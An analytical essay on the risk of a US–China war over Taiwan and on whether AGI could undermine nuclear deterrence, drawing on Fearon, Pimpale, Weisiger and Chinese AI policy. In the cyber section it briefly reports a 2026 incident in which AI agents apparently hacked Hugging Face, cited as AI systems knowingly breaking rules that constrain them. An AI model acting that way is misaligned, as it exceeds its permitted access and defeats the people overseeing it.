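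The package could raise or lower the estimate. Once delivered, better air defences would lower the risk by increasing China's expected losses in an attack. But approval would anger Beijing, might break the trade truce, and would give Chinese leaders a small reason to act before delivery. Delay keeps relations calm for now, but it leaves Taiwan weaker and suggests that American support is negotiable. Even before Trump called the second package a bargaining chip, most of the experts whom Lin and colleagues surveyed thought Beijing saw the American commitment weakening.

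The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 also raises doubt about whether the United States has enough weapons to defend Taiwan. Taiwan's defence ministry thinks the PLA is studying how fast American forces used up ammunition and air defence missiles, according to The Straits Times' *‘Unpredictable’ China strengthening air and sea control nearby, says Taiwan*. US officials have also been checking whether they have enough. Chinese planners might decide that the United States was willing to fight but short of missiles.

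### What the 2027 date means

Much of the public alarm about Taiwan focuses on 2027, the PLA's centenary. Xi has directed the PLA to be able by then to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan if he orders one, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). The Pentagon concludes in its report that Beijing expects its forces to be able to win such a war by the end of 2027. Small Wars Journal quotes two other PLA goals for that year from the report: a "strategic counterbalance" to the United States in nuclear and other strategic fields, and the ability to deter and control other countries in the region.

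All of these are goals for readiness, but people often mistake them for a date of attack. Americans began to speak of a "Davidson window" after Admiral Philip Davidson, then the top US commander in the region, warned in 2021 that China might move on Taiwan within six years. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) says the Pentagon had projected that Beijing wanted to take the island by force as early as 2027, which confuses being able to invade with wanting to.

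The US intelligence agencies judged in their Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. They expect Beijing to prefer unification without force if possible, as Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reports. They also think Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be "extremely challenging" and carry a high risk of failure, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026).

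The two documents are compatible because the Pentagon described what Xi wants his forces to be able to do, while the intelligence agencies described what he plans to do with them. A leader can prepare for a war he hopes to avoid, and the preparation may help him get his way without fighting.

The intelligence finding is still narrower than some headlines suggested. It covers plans for an invasion, not a blockade, and a leader can change plans much faster than he can build a fleet. The Star also notes that the public version gave no reasoning and appeared as Trump was softening his tone toward China. The risk will not drop when 2027 ends. If the PLA meets its goal, Xi will have an option in 2028 and 2030 that he did not have before.

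### How ready the PLA is

The strongest evidence of progress is an exercise in August 2025, which Wu and Erickson (2026) call a "capstone" because it combined elements the PLA had practised separately in earlier years. In this simulated invasion of Taiwan, civilian landing craft put forces directly ashore, and troops used a floating causeway and worked around obstacles on the beach. But the exercise took place in favourable weather and seas, and without enemy fire.

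Taiwan's defence ministry has good reason to take the threat seriously, but in its 2026 report it judged the PLA's capability for a large-scale landing "insufficient", according to RTP's *Taiwan diz que China está a intensificar preparativos para eventual bloqueio* (2026). US intelligence agencies call the PLA's progress "steady but uneven".

Xi has purged many of his senior commanders. In *Latest Pentagon Report*, Andrew Erickson (2026) reads the Pentagon's evidence as showing that the PLA keeps advancing toward the 2027 goal despite the purge. Taiwan's ministry calls the purge "unprecedented" and thinks it makes Beijing's decisions harder to predict.

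The purges probably lower the risk of war for the next few years. New commanders need time to learn to run a complicated joint operation, and a leader who distrusts his generals has reason to doubt their promises of victory. The purges could raise the risk later if the officers who survive are the ones least willing to tell Xi that an invasion would fail. He might then start a war that a better-informed leader would have avoided. This is a version of Fearon's problem of private information, except that officers withhold the information from their own leader rather than one state withholding it from another.

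### Blockade and pressure short of war

An invasion is the worst case, but many specialists think Beijing would try something less drastic first. The mildest option is a quarantine, in which coast guard ships stop and inspect vessels bound for Taiwan and China presents the operation as law enforcement. In a blockade, China's navy and air force would close the island's ports and air routes. Taiwan imports many of its essential goods, so either could force its government to negotiate without China landing troops.

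Taiwan's defence ministry found that recent PLA exercises have all centred on control of the island's sea lanes. Taiwan's forces have adjusted, and in 2026 a quarantine and blockade were central to Han Kuang, their largest annual exercise, for the first time. In the scenario RTP describes, China had closed the west coast ports, so aid had to come in from the east. A minehunter cleared a route, and navy and coast guard ships escorted a landing ship that stood in for a cargo vessel.

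China's most recent large deployment showed how hard these signals are to read. In early November 2026, a senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that China had massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region without announcing an exercise. According to Khaleej Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026), the official said the deployment was larger than "Justice Mission 2025", China's last named drills around the island, and included simulated attacks on Taiwanese cities. The official called it "silent intimidation" ahead of the Shenzhen summit.

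In the CSIS analysis *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (2026), Linda Yang thinks the surge was more likely several overlapping operations than one coordinated exercise, which would make it less alarming as a rehearsal. The official had better access to intelligence than Yang, but also an interest in drawing attention to the threat. Either way, Chinese fleets of this size have become common enough near Taiwan that they may no longer give much warning of a real blockade.

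Pressure short of war raises the chance of a crisis more than the chance of a war. Beijing has less to lose from it than from war, so its leaders are more likely to try it, and the United States then faces the awkward decision of whether to fire first. It also gives both governments days or weeks to talk. The national security analyst Brandon Weichert told Kapper that a blockade would be better for China than an invasion, and that China could probably get what it wants from Taiwan within a decade through diplomacy.

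### Accidents at sea and in the air

Savit warned Kapper that a blockade would bring Chinese ships closer to Japanese waters and make accidents with American and allied navies more likely. Some of that risk already exists. CSIS counted 3,764 PLA flights in 2025 into Taiwan's air defence identification zone, where Taiwan expects approaching aircraft to identify themselves. That was about ten a day, and 22.4% more than in 2024.

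As a rough calculation, if one such flight in 350,000 ends in a deadly collision or shooting, the chance of at least one such incident in ten years is about 10% at the 2025 rate. It is much less likely that the incident would then lead to a war between the United States and China, because most of these flights meet Taiwanese aircraft and both governments would have strong reasons to prevent escalation. US defence officials say they want to keep lines of communication with China open for this purpose. An accident would be more dangerous if one side already suspected an attack.

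### What specialists say about the likelihood

Savit told Kapper in May 2026 that it was "unlikely that China will invade Taiwan in the next five years". He thinks China wants a credible threat of invasion, but that having one "does not mean an invasion is imminent". After the May summit, however, an unnamed adviser to Trump told the news site Axios that there was a "much higher likelihood" of Taiwan being "on the table" within five years. Weichert rejected that opinion outright. Davidson's six-year window closes in 2027, and what he feared has not happened so far. None of these people based their view on AGI.

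The table uses invented figures to show how the parts of an estimate like Cole's fit together. Cole is the China specialist in the earlier example, who puts the ten-year risk of a US–China war over Taiwan at 10%. The table counts each war under the event that began it.

| How it begins | Chance in ten years | Chance that the US and China then fight | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
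| Blockade or quarantine | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Deadly accident | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Total | | | 10% |

Cole can agree with Savit that an invasion is unlikely and still put the total risk at 10%, because half of that risk comes from blockades. If Cole halved the chance of an invasion because of the Annual Threat Assessment, the total would fall only to 7.6%.

A weaker American commitment to Taiwan can put the island in far more danger while lowering the risk of a US–China war. If the commitment weakens, Cole raises the chance of an invasion to 12% and of a blockade to 35%, but lowers the chance that the United States fights to 35% in an invasion and 12% in a blockade. The risk of a US–China war then falls to 8.6%. Specialists who agree that Trump has weakened deterrence can therefore disagree about whether he has made a US–China war more likely.

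### Why AI seldom appears

Cole's table has no row for AI. When specialists and defence officials discuss AI, they mostly treat it as one military technology among several. A passage of the Pentagon's report quoted by Deseret News (2026) lists it with biotechnology and hypersonic missiles, and Taiwan's defence ministry mentions it as an aid to its own commanders' decisions. In both cases, AI makes an army somewhat better at fighting. AI-focused analysts worry instead that a government might go to war over AI itself.

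AI could change Cole's total only by changing one of the figures in the table, and it affects most of them slowly. An invasion depends on moving a large army across a sea and supplying it under fire. AI might help to design better landing ships, but shipyards would still have to build them and crews would have to train on them. Taiwanese politics and the Party's claim have little to do with progress in AI. American willingness to fight depends on who is president, what allies would do and how many missiles are in stock. To add one percentage point to Cole's total through invasions alone, AI would have to make an invasion about a fifth more likely within the decade.

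The argument is strongest for landing ships and weaker for the opening hours of a war. Taiwan's ministry thinks the PLA wants to destroy the island's command systems and air defences early in a conflict, and is learning from the swarms of cheap drones in Ukraine. Better AI could improve drones, targeting and cyberattacks within months, because most of the improvement is in software. A blockade also needs far fewer landing ships than an invasion, so a specialist who expects a blockade has less reason to ignore AI than one who expects a landing, although better drones would help the defender too.

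Chinese diplomacy gives specialists another reason to put Taiwan first. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi described AI as a field for cooperation, said the two countries should keep it under human control, and reserved his warning for Taiwan. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that the Taiwan question bears directly on strategic stability between the two countries. This is only moderate evidence about what Chinese leaders fear, because a government thinking of sabotaging American data centres would be unlikely to announce it at a summit.

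### A war over Taiwan could come first

Some AI-focused writers accept much of this. The forum post on Taiwan and AI timelines, which quotes Manifold's figures, argues that most AI forecasts assume any war over Taiwan would be about AI. In the original AI 2027 scenario, for example, Chinese leaders consider a blockade or an invasion only in response to the American lead in computing power. The writer thinks Xi might well act for other reasons before he or his successor pays serious attention to AGI. The commitment problem could arise without AI, because Chinese leaders might see the next few years as their best chance before slower growth and an ageing population weaken China relative to the United States.

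Even an analyst who thinks AGI will probably arrive within the decade should place most of the risk of a Taiwan war before it, if the yearly chance of each event stays constant and neither affects the other. On those assumptions, Ames, who gives AGI a 60% chance within ten years, should expect about 6.6 of the ten percentage points of Taiwan risk to fall before AGI arrives. Cole, who gives it 20%, should expect about 9.

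If that happened, the AI-centred account of war would still hold, but later. A war over Taiwan would probably slow AI everywhere by cutting the supply of advanced chips. One estimate quoted in the post is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker. A more pessimistic one is that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. AGI would then arrive after the two governments had recently fought each other, and the side trailing in AI would have even less reason to trust the leader's promises.

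One weakness of this calculation is that leaders may take AGI seriously long before it exists. Trump and Xi were already discussing "super intelligence" in 2026, although as a topic for cooperation, which is far from a reason for war. If either government came to believe in 2028 that AGI would be decisive, a Taiwan crisis in 2029 would no longer be separate from AI. The post's writer thinks Manifold's figure for an invasion by the end of 2027 is a bit high, and concedes that the argument matters less to anyone confident that superintelligence will be close before 2030.

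## Would AGI give one country a decisive advantage?

Fear of a rival's AGI is a good reason for war only if losing the race would be a disaster. The trailing country's leaders would have to think that the winner could destroy their nuclear weapons before they could use them, or could become so rich and well armed that resistance would fail. If neither is possible, a nuclear power could tolerate the harm of coming second. AI-focused analysts who expect a decisive strategic advantage think at least one of these is possible. James Fearon, whose theory of war both sides use, thinks neither is likely.

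### How AGI might disarm a nuclear power

A nuclear power protects itself with a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing any first attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways an attacker could take that ability away. It could destroy all its rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could cut the communications that leaders need to order a launch, or it could build missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

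*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives one of the most concrete accounts of how AI could help a country disarm a rival. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the main obstacle has always been cost. In his illustration, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender can't afford to keep up. If AI did most of the engineering for one side, its interceptors might cost $100,000 while the other side still paid $1 million for a missile.

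Cheap engineering would then make several huge projects affordable at once. Radar satellites could look for the faint wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface, and laser satellites could detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. The radar satellites would also track the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop any missiles that got through. Pimpale thinks all this could be realistic by the mid-2030s, and that the country behind could not keep up by building more missiles, because each missile would cost more than defeating it.

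Pimpale's $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold cut in cost, but he expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only tenfold, which would bring the interceptor from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile. His evidence comes from two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and 21–22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would still be about a third to a half of what they are now. A tenfold cut would also require AI to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the cost of making and launching the rockets, part of which is physical work and materials. Pimpale points out that components are expensive mostly because of design and testing, so some of that cost would fall too. But even after a full tenfold cut, the interceptor would cost as much as the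 missile, and his attacker would have to win by outspending its rival.

Faster economic growth could also give one country a decisive advantage by making its economy much larger than its rival's. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade unless countries agree to slow down. If one country made that much progress while its rival advanced at the normal speed, it would be about 90 years ahead at the end of the decade, roughly the gap between today's armed forces and those of the 1930s.

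*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, models an extreme case in which the first country to build AGI it can control dominates its rival in every field, and the rival cannot retaliate. Waiting therefore does not make a country safer, whereas in a nuclear standoff a country that waits survives. This result depends on the assumption that retaliation would be impossible, which Fearon disputes.

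### Why Fearon thinks deterrence would survive

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in the volume edited by Mitre and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country take large amounts of territory from a nuclear power. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence. Nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and American wealth has not persuaded its leaders to give them up.

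Fearon compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, in which size and strength counted for a lot. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can beat a stronger opponent. On this view, even extremely fast economic growth would give the United States or China little power over the other on anything the other considered vital.

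To overcome nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks a nuclear power would have many ways to prevent both, even without AGI of its own.

- **Air gaps.** Governments already keep much of their nuclear command equipment off outside networks, and could do so more thoroughly. Some links need radio, but encryption combined with random codes printed on paper could protect those. A cyberattack on communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government.
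- **Randomisation.** If a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, AGI cannot predict the choice, because it lacks the information about the toss. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably on the same principle.
- **Submarines and decoys.** The attacker has to find submarines, missile trucks, bombers and buried weapons at the same moment, and decoys make the search as hard as the defender likes. If AI made the oceans transparent, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies.
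- **Smuggled and pre-placed weapons.** Missile defence does not stop a bomb that arrives some other way. A country could hide small nuclear devices in its rival's territory or on the seabed, or release underwater drones near its ports. Drug smugglers get past border controls all the time, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

Hiding nuclear bombs in each other's cities would probably preserve deterrence, but the two governments would have to worry about theft, accidents and the discovery of a device during a crisis. Fearon accepts that a race to restore deterrence could be dangerous as well as expensive.

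Fearon's most general argument is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. A government can practise an air defence operation many times, but it can attack all of another country's nuclear forces only once. The plan would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and he does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success without real test data.

In a hypothetical strike on 1,000 targets, where each attack has an independent 99.9% chance of working, the chance of destroying every target is only about 37%. Aiming two weapons at each target raises that chance to about 99.9%, so a rich attacker can compensate for unreliable machines. But a second missile doesn't help against a submarine the attacker hasn't found, so the case for deterrence rests mostly on how well countries can hide their forces from AI.

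### Arguing about unlimited powers

People who expect AGI to be decisive can reply that it would get past each of these defences. If operators sit behind an air gap, AGI could brainwash or blackmail them. If countries smuggle bombs, AGI could detect every one. Fearon calls this kind of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. Anyone who assumes AGI can do anything physics permits can always name another threat, and no policy can protect against all of them.

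He adds that such a premise would not support racing even if it were true. If AGI did bring godlike powers, nobody could trust even their own government with them, so the only rational course would be to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary. This is a good reply to people who want the United States to win the race, but it has less effect on the researchers at MIRI, who already want a worldwide halt.

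Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have imagined viruses, but biological warfare became a real risk. They are right that Fearon cannot rule out a threat because he cannot imagine it, but their example does not show how likely any particular danger is.

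Winter-Levy distinguished on 80,000 Hours between AI improving methods states already use and AI inventing methods nobody can anticipate. Fearon's countermeasures address the first possibility. There is little evidence either way on the second, so part of the disagreement depends on how much probability a person assigns to inventions no one has thought of. Two people who assign 1% and 30% could agree completely about submarines and satellites and still reach very different conclusions.

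### Finding weapons and hiding them

The best-known work on the search problem is Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which focuses on sensor fusion, the combining of readings from many sensors into one picture of where the enemy's weapons are. According to Fearon, Geist argues that when information is missing and the situation is complex enough, the problem becomes too hard for any computer, perhaps including a quantum one. Such proofs generally concern the hardest cases, and a good approximation is often enough in practice. But one might not be enough here, because an attacker that finds 95% of the weapons still loses cities to the rest.

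Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, describes Geist's idea that AI may work as a "fog of war machine", improving deception more than detection. A defender could use it to produce many false signals, so deterrence would be more likely to survive than if AI only improved sensors.

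Submarines are the most important case. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a defender could also play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers as decoys. Russian and Chinese submarines usually stay near home, where friendly sensors can help protect them. Each submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a first strike that missed one would probably fail. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

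The satellites Pimpale describes would have to overcome all of these obstacles. By his own account, radar detects submarine wakes only in certain conditions and lasers need clear weather, but a first strike would require knowing the position of every submarine at the same moment.

The Cold War offers some support for the other side. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Such an advantage can therefore last for years. The United States never used it to attack, though the submarines were only one part of the Soviet nuclear force.

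### Time lags in the defence

Fearon's countermeasures exist, but a country would need time to put them in place. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they report that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, and that the first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031. If AI speeds up weapons research, an attacker might find new weaknesses faster than the defender could repair the old ones. They also doubt that every weakness could be repaired.

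Their remedy is close to Fearon's. They want the United States to prepare many different ways to retaliate, including weapons it once developed and chose not to deploy, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They admit this could start a destabilising arms race. The laboratory would benefit from such a programme, so their recommendation calls for some caution, but the timetables are hard to dispute.

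Slow procurement also delays the attacker, which would have to build and launch thousands of satellites and interceptors where other countries could watch. To preserve deterrence, the defender has to notice the buildup and respond before the attacker finishes. If the attacker needs six years and the defender notices after two, the defender has four years to respond. Deterrence holds if it can scatter its bombers, build decoys and prepare smuggled weapons in three years, even if new submarines would take eleven. If AI cut the attacker's time to two years, the defender would notice too late.

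Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a fast takeoff, in which AI improves extremely quickly, "could really change the calculus" on deterrence. Fearon says his arguments do not depend critically on how soon AGI arrives, and that seems right. They depend more on how quickly a country with AGI could use it to produce military equipment.

### A temporary lead in cyber weapons

Time lags matter most in cyber warfare, because a country can copy and deploy new software without building anything. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is generally sceptical of AGI's military importance, but in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) he calls cyber warfare the most plausible area for AGI to do far better than people. Fearon also concedes that a country might gain a great deal, at least briefly, if it could find every intrusion in its own systems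 while disabling its rival's communications and targeting, though he does not know whether that is realistic.

AI can already find and exploit weaknesses in real systems. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Pimpale thinks a country is unlikely to hack its rival's missile-warning systems outright, but he points out that Anthropic's Mythos model can discover software vulnerabilities. He thinks an attacker could use such vulnerabilities to delay a launch or reduce leaders' confidence in the warnings.

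The Hugging Face case suggests that a country with better AI could do a lot of damage to companies and ordinary networks. It is weak evidence about nuclear command, because the most sensitive equipment there is off the internet. Weisiger thinks AGI would have no reliable way around this kind of air gap, and he notes that Russia's cyberattacks have not disabled Ukrainian society. But air gaps sometimes fail. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian plant, and investigators think it probably got in on a portable drive.

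Fearon thinks that equally good AI on both sides might make war slightly less likely, since neither could be sure that its systems would work in an attack. A large lead for one side is more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, which is the problem of private information in Fearon's theory.

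### Why small gains could still matter in a crisis

Suppose Fearon is right and no country can be sure of disarming another. AI could still raise the chance of a successful strike from, say, 50% to 90%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the least that a successful nuclear first strike must be worth before a country should attempt it:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

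π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the up-front cost. If the up-front cost is negligible, a strike with a 50% chance of success makes sense only if victory is worth at least as much as the damage from retaliation. At 90%, victory has to be worth only a ninth as much, and at 99% about a hundredth.

In peacetime this probably makes little difference, because a leader who attacked would risk losing major cities and could wait instead. Fearon thinks few leaders would find a planned first strike worth the risk. In a severe crisis, however, a leader may expect the other side to strike first, so waiting may not preserve peace. Fearon considers this mutual fear the likelier danger and would address it by making second-strike forces more robust.

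That remedy works only if leaders trust it. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire, and Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI. Pimpale expects trouble before anyone has finished building the satellites he describes, as worried governments allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors report an attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the leading power might also be tempted to strike before it lost its advantage, if it expected rivals to acquire effective missile defences.

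As in 1914, these fears would probably do the most harm in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan. Fearon also thinks that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region early in an attack on the island, though Chinese missiles already threaten those forces. China specialists could therefore reject the idea of a decisive advantage and still have reason to raise their estimates of war risk slightly.

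### The ordinary frictions of war

Fearon discusses conventional war fairly briefly, but Weisiger gives it most of his attention. Weisiger thinks AGI could make better and faster decisions than people, but that both advantages have limits. Opponents in war avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist loses some of the time. Germany defeated France in 1940 through a clever deception, but the plan could have ended with the German army surrounded. AGI might find the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail.

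Speed has similar limits. In Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting, and any effective weapon becomes an obvious target. Winning also requires factories that can replace losses, and AGI would have to improve those too. Weisiger adds that military victory does not guarantee political control, since the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq despite overwhelming force. Those cases matter less if the aim is only to destroy a rival's weapons, but they count against the idea that AGI would let one country run the world.

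### Inventing AGI and putting it to use

CNAS researchers argue that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied how countries did this with earlier technologies. In the 2023 interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he argues that analysts give too much weight to a country's ability to invent technologies and too little to its ability to spread them through the economy. He cites the United States, which produced few major inventions in the late nineteenth century but was very good at adopting European ones, such as advances in chemical engineering, and the Soviet Union, which had excellent scientists but struggled to get their work into its industry.

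Ding thought in 2023 that China was much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. He counted about 400 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, and about 100 Chinese ones. His comments on Chinese AI models are out of date, but his main argument does not depend on them. If he is right, the first country to build AGI might not gain the most from it, and a country in second place would have more reason to copy its rival than to attack it.

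AI-focused analysts can reply that AGI would remove the bottleneck Ding emphasises, the need for a wide pool of trained engineers, because it would by definition be able to do much of their work. Fearon thinks engineers are only part of the problem. Someone would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small disagreements among people and organisations with different interests, and more intelligence does not remove those conflicts of interest. AGI seems likely to spread faster than electricity or computers did, but it is uncertain whether that would take two years or twenty, and the argument about decisive advantage depends heavily on the answer.

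### The danger Fearon considers greater

Fearon thinks governments should worry more about weapons of mass destruction becoming available to many more people. If AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he considers it obvious that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. States have reason to hold back because their enemies could retaliate and the disease could infect their own population. A small group that cares about neither is much harder to deter. He also expects AI to make propaganda more effective and worsen public distrust.

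His position has some tension. He doubts that AGI could quickly produce a superweapon for a state, partly because factories and testing take time, but a terrorist would also need a laboratory and a way to spread the weapon. He answers that a pathogen can spread by itself, so the maker has to produce it only once. He notes that experts disagree about whether AI could design such a pathogen.

This danger gives the United States and China a reason to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against the spread of nuclear weapons. Fearon expects cooperation to be harder this time, because the same research brings enormous medical benefits and inspectors would struggle to tell what is prohibited.

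### What would change each side's mind

Evidence about hiding, building and copying would be more useful than higher scores on AI benchmarks, because Fearon's argument already allows for superintelligence.

| Question | Would support a decisive advantage | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI find submarines? | A navy follows every one of a rival's missile submarines for months, despite decoys | AI-equipped searchers keep losing quiet submarines in exercises |
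| Can AI get past air gaps? | AI reaches isolated, well-defended systems in realistic tests without an insider | Attacks keep succeeding only against connected systems |
| Does AI make weapons much cheaper and faster to build? | Interceptors cost less than the missiles they stop, and new designs enter service within months | Prices and schedules barely change although AI does most of the engineering |
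| How long does a lead last? | The leader pulls further ahead while rivals fail to copy it | Rivals match the best systems within months |

Outsiders will have trouble observing the first two, because navies keep submarine tracking secret and governments rarely publish tests on their own command systems. A government might therefore know for years that its submarines were vulnerable while outside experts were still telling it that deterrence was safe. The last two should be easier to follow, through defence contracts and comparisons of American and Chinese models.

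## Does Beijing believe it is in a race to AGI?

Chinese leaders' beliefs about AGI could matter more for the risk of war than AGI's actual capabilities. In the earlier worked example, Ames, the AI-focused analyst, gives a 50% chance that leaders would believe AGI to be decisive once it was close, and Cole, the China specialist, gives 10%. Outsiders can't check either figure directly, but they can study China's published plans, what its officials and companies say about AGI, and what its military writers worry about.

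Chinese officials see AI as a contest with the United States. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of the rivalry, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). People who accept the race narrative also think the contest ends at AGI, and that whoever gets there first keeps a lasting lead. A government can spend heavily on AI for factories, hospitals and weapons without believing either claim.

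### Competing over other things

Specialists on Chinese technology mostly doubt that Beijing believes it is in a race to AGI. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article in The Wire China, argues that the story of an escalating race between the two countries is "powerful, yet misleading" because only American companies are racing.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, writes in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that Chinese technology leaders and researchers talk openly about AGI, but policymakers don't seem focused on a race to it. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he describes what Chinese companies compete over instead. They try to get more out of fewer chips, give away models that developers abroad can download and adapt, and put AI into cars, phones and robots. Chan thinks they do this partly because they cannot match American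 spending on computing power and partly because government policy steers them toward practical uses.

Official targets suggest that Beijing is more focused on spreading the use of AI than on reaching AGI first. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to a Foreign Policy article summarised in Russian in Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*. It is unclear what counts as penetration, but a government trying to reach AGI first would more likely set goals for the ability of its best models or the size of its computing clusters. Beijing has also limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect domestic chipmakers, according to Brookings. That would be an odd choice if it expected AGI within a few years, but it would make sense if it expected a long contest and feared depending on American suppliers.

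Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, stresses how little the state directs the country's AI companies. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he describes them as rivals fighting one another to survive, and says neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. But he says the state can still direct these companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake.

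Graylin compares US and Chinese AI strategies to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, which feeds both for a month, or each can catch a hare alone, which feeds one for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In his version, the United States is chasing superintelligence, the stag, by itself, while China collects hares by spreading useful AI through its economy.

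This is a good description of what the two countries are doing, but it assumes that the United States can't gain a decisive advantage by catching the stag alone. That assumption matters for the risk of war, because China's hares would not protect it if superintelligence were decisive. Graylin thinks any lead would disappear within weeks or months. Chinese leaders have far more to fear from American AGI if they expect the lead to last.

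### The believer and the sceptic

In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate between a believer, who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a sceptic. They mostly disagree about how to interpret the same facts.

| Point in dispute | The believer | The sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Early plans | In 2017 the government set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. | Officials then wanted facial recognition, surveillance and industrial automation. Their AI "megaproject" gave about $300 million to dozens of small projects. |
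| DeepSeek's rise | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks. | Hardware companies got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and the government's next work report promised wider use of AI, not AGI. |
| Caution | Prominent Chinese thinkers fear AGI could threaten humanity, which makes sense only if they take it seriously. | Baidu waited months for a licence before it could offer its chatbot to the public. Governments in a race don't do that. |
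| Money | The Bank of China promised AI companies and projects 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years. | The American Stargate project planned to spend $100 billion a year. The bank's money also covers robots, new materials and low-altitude aviation. |
| Chips | China would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls let it buy them. | China added an estimated million AI chips in 2024 but spread them over small clusters, many of them underused. |

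ChinaTalk's writers sided with sceptics of the claim that Beijing believes it is in a race to AGI. They found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon and no central project to build it. They also criticised the question, because "China" includes founders who dream of AGI, officials who want practical results and investors who waver.

The sceptic's points about money are stronger than the one about chips. Even on a generous reading, the Bank of China's promise amounts to $28 billion a year for the whole industry. The chips could be scattered because local governments and companies compete for them, which would be a sign of poor coordination, not of doubt about AGI. The argument from caution is also weaker than it looks, because a government that wants powerful AI may still insist on controlling what a chatbot tells the public.

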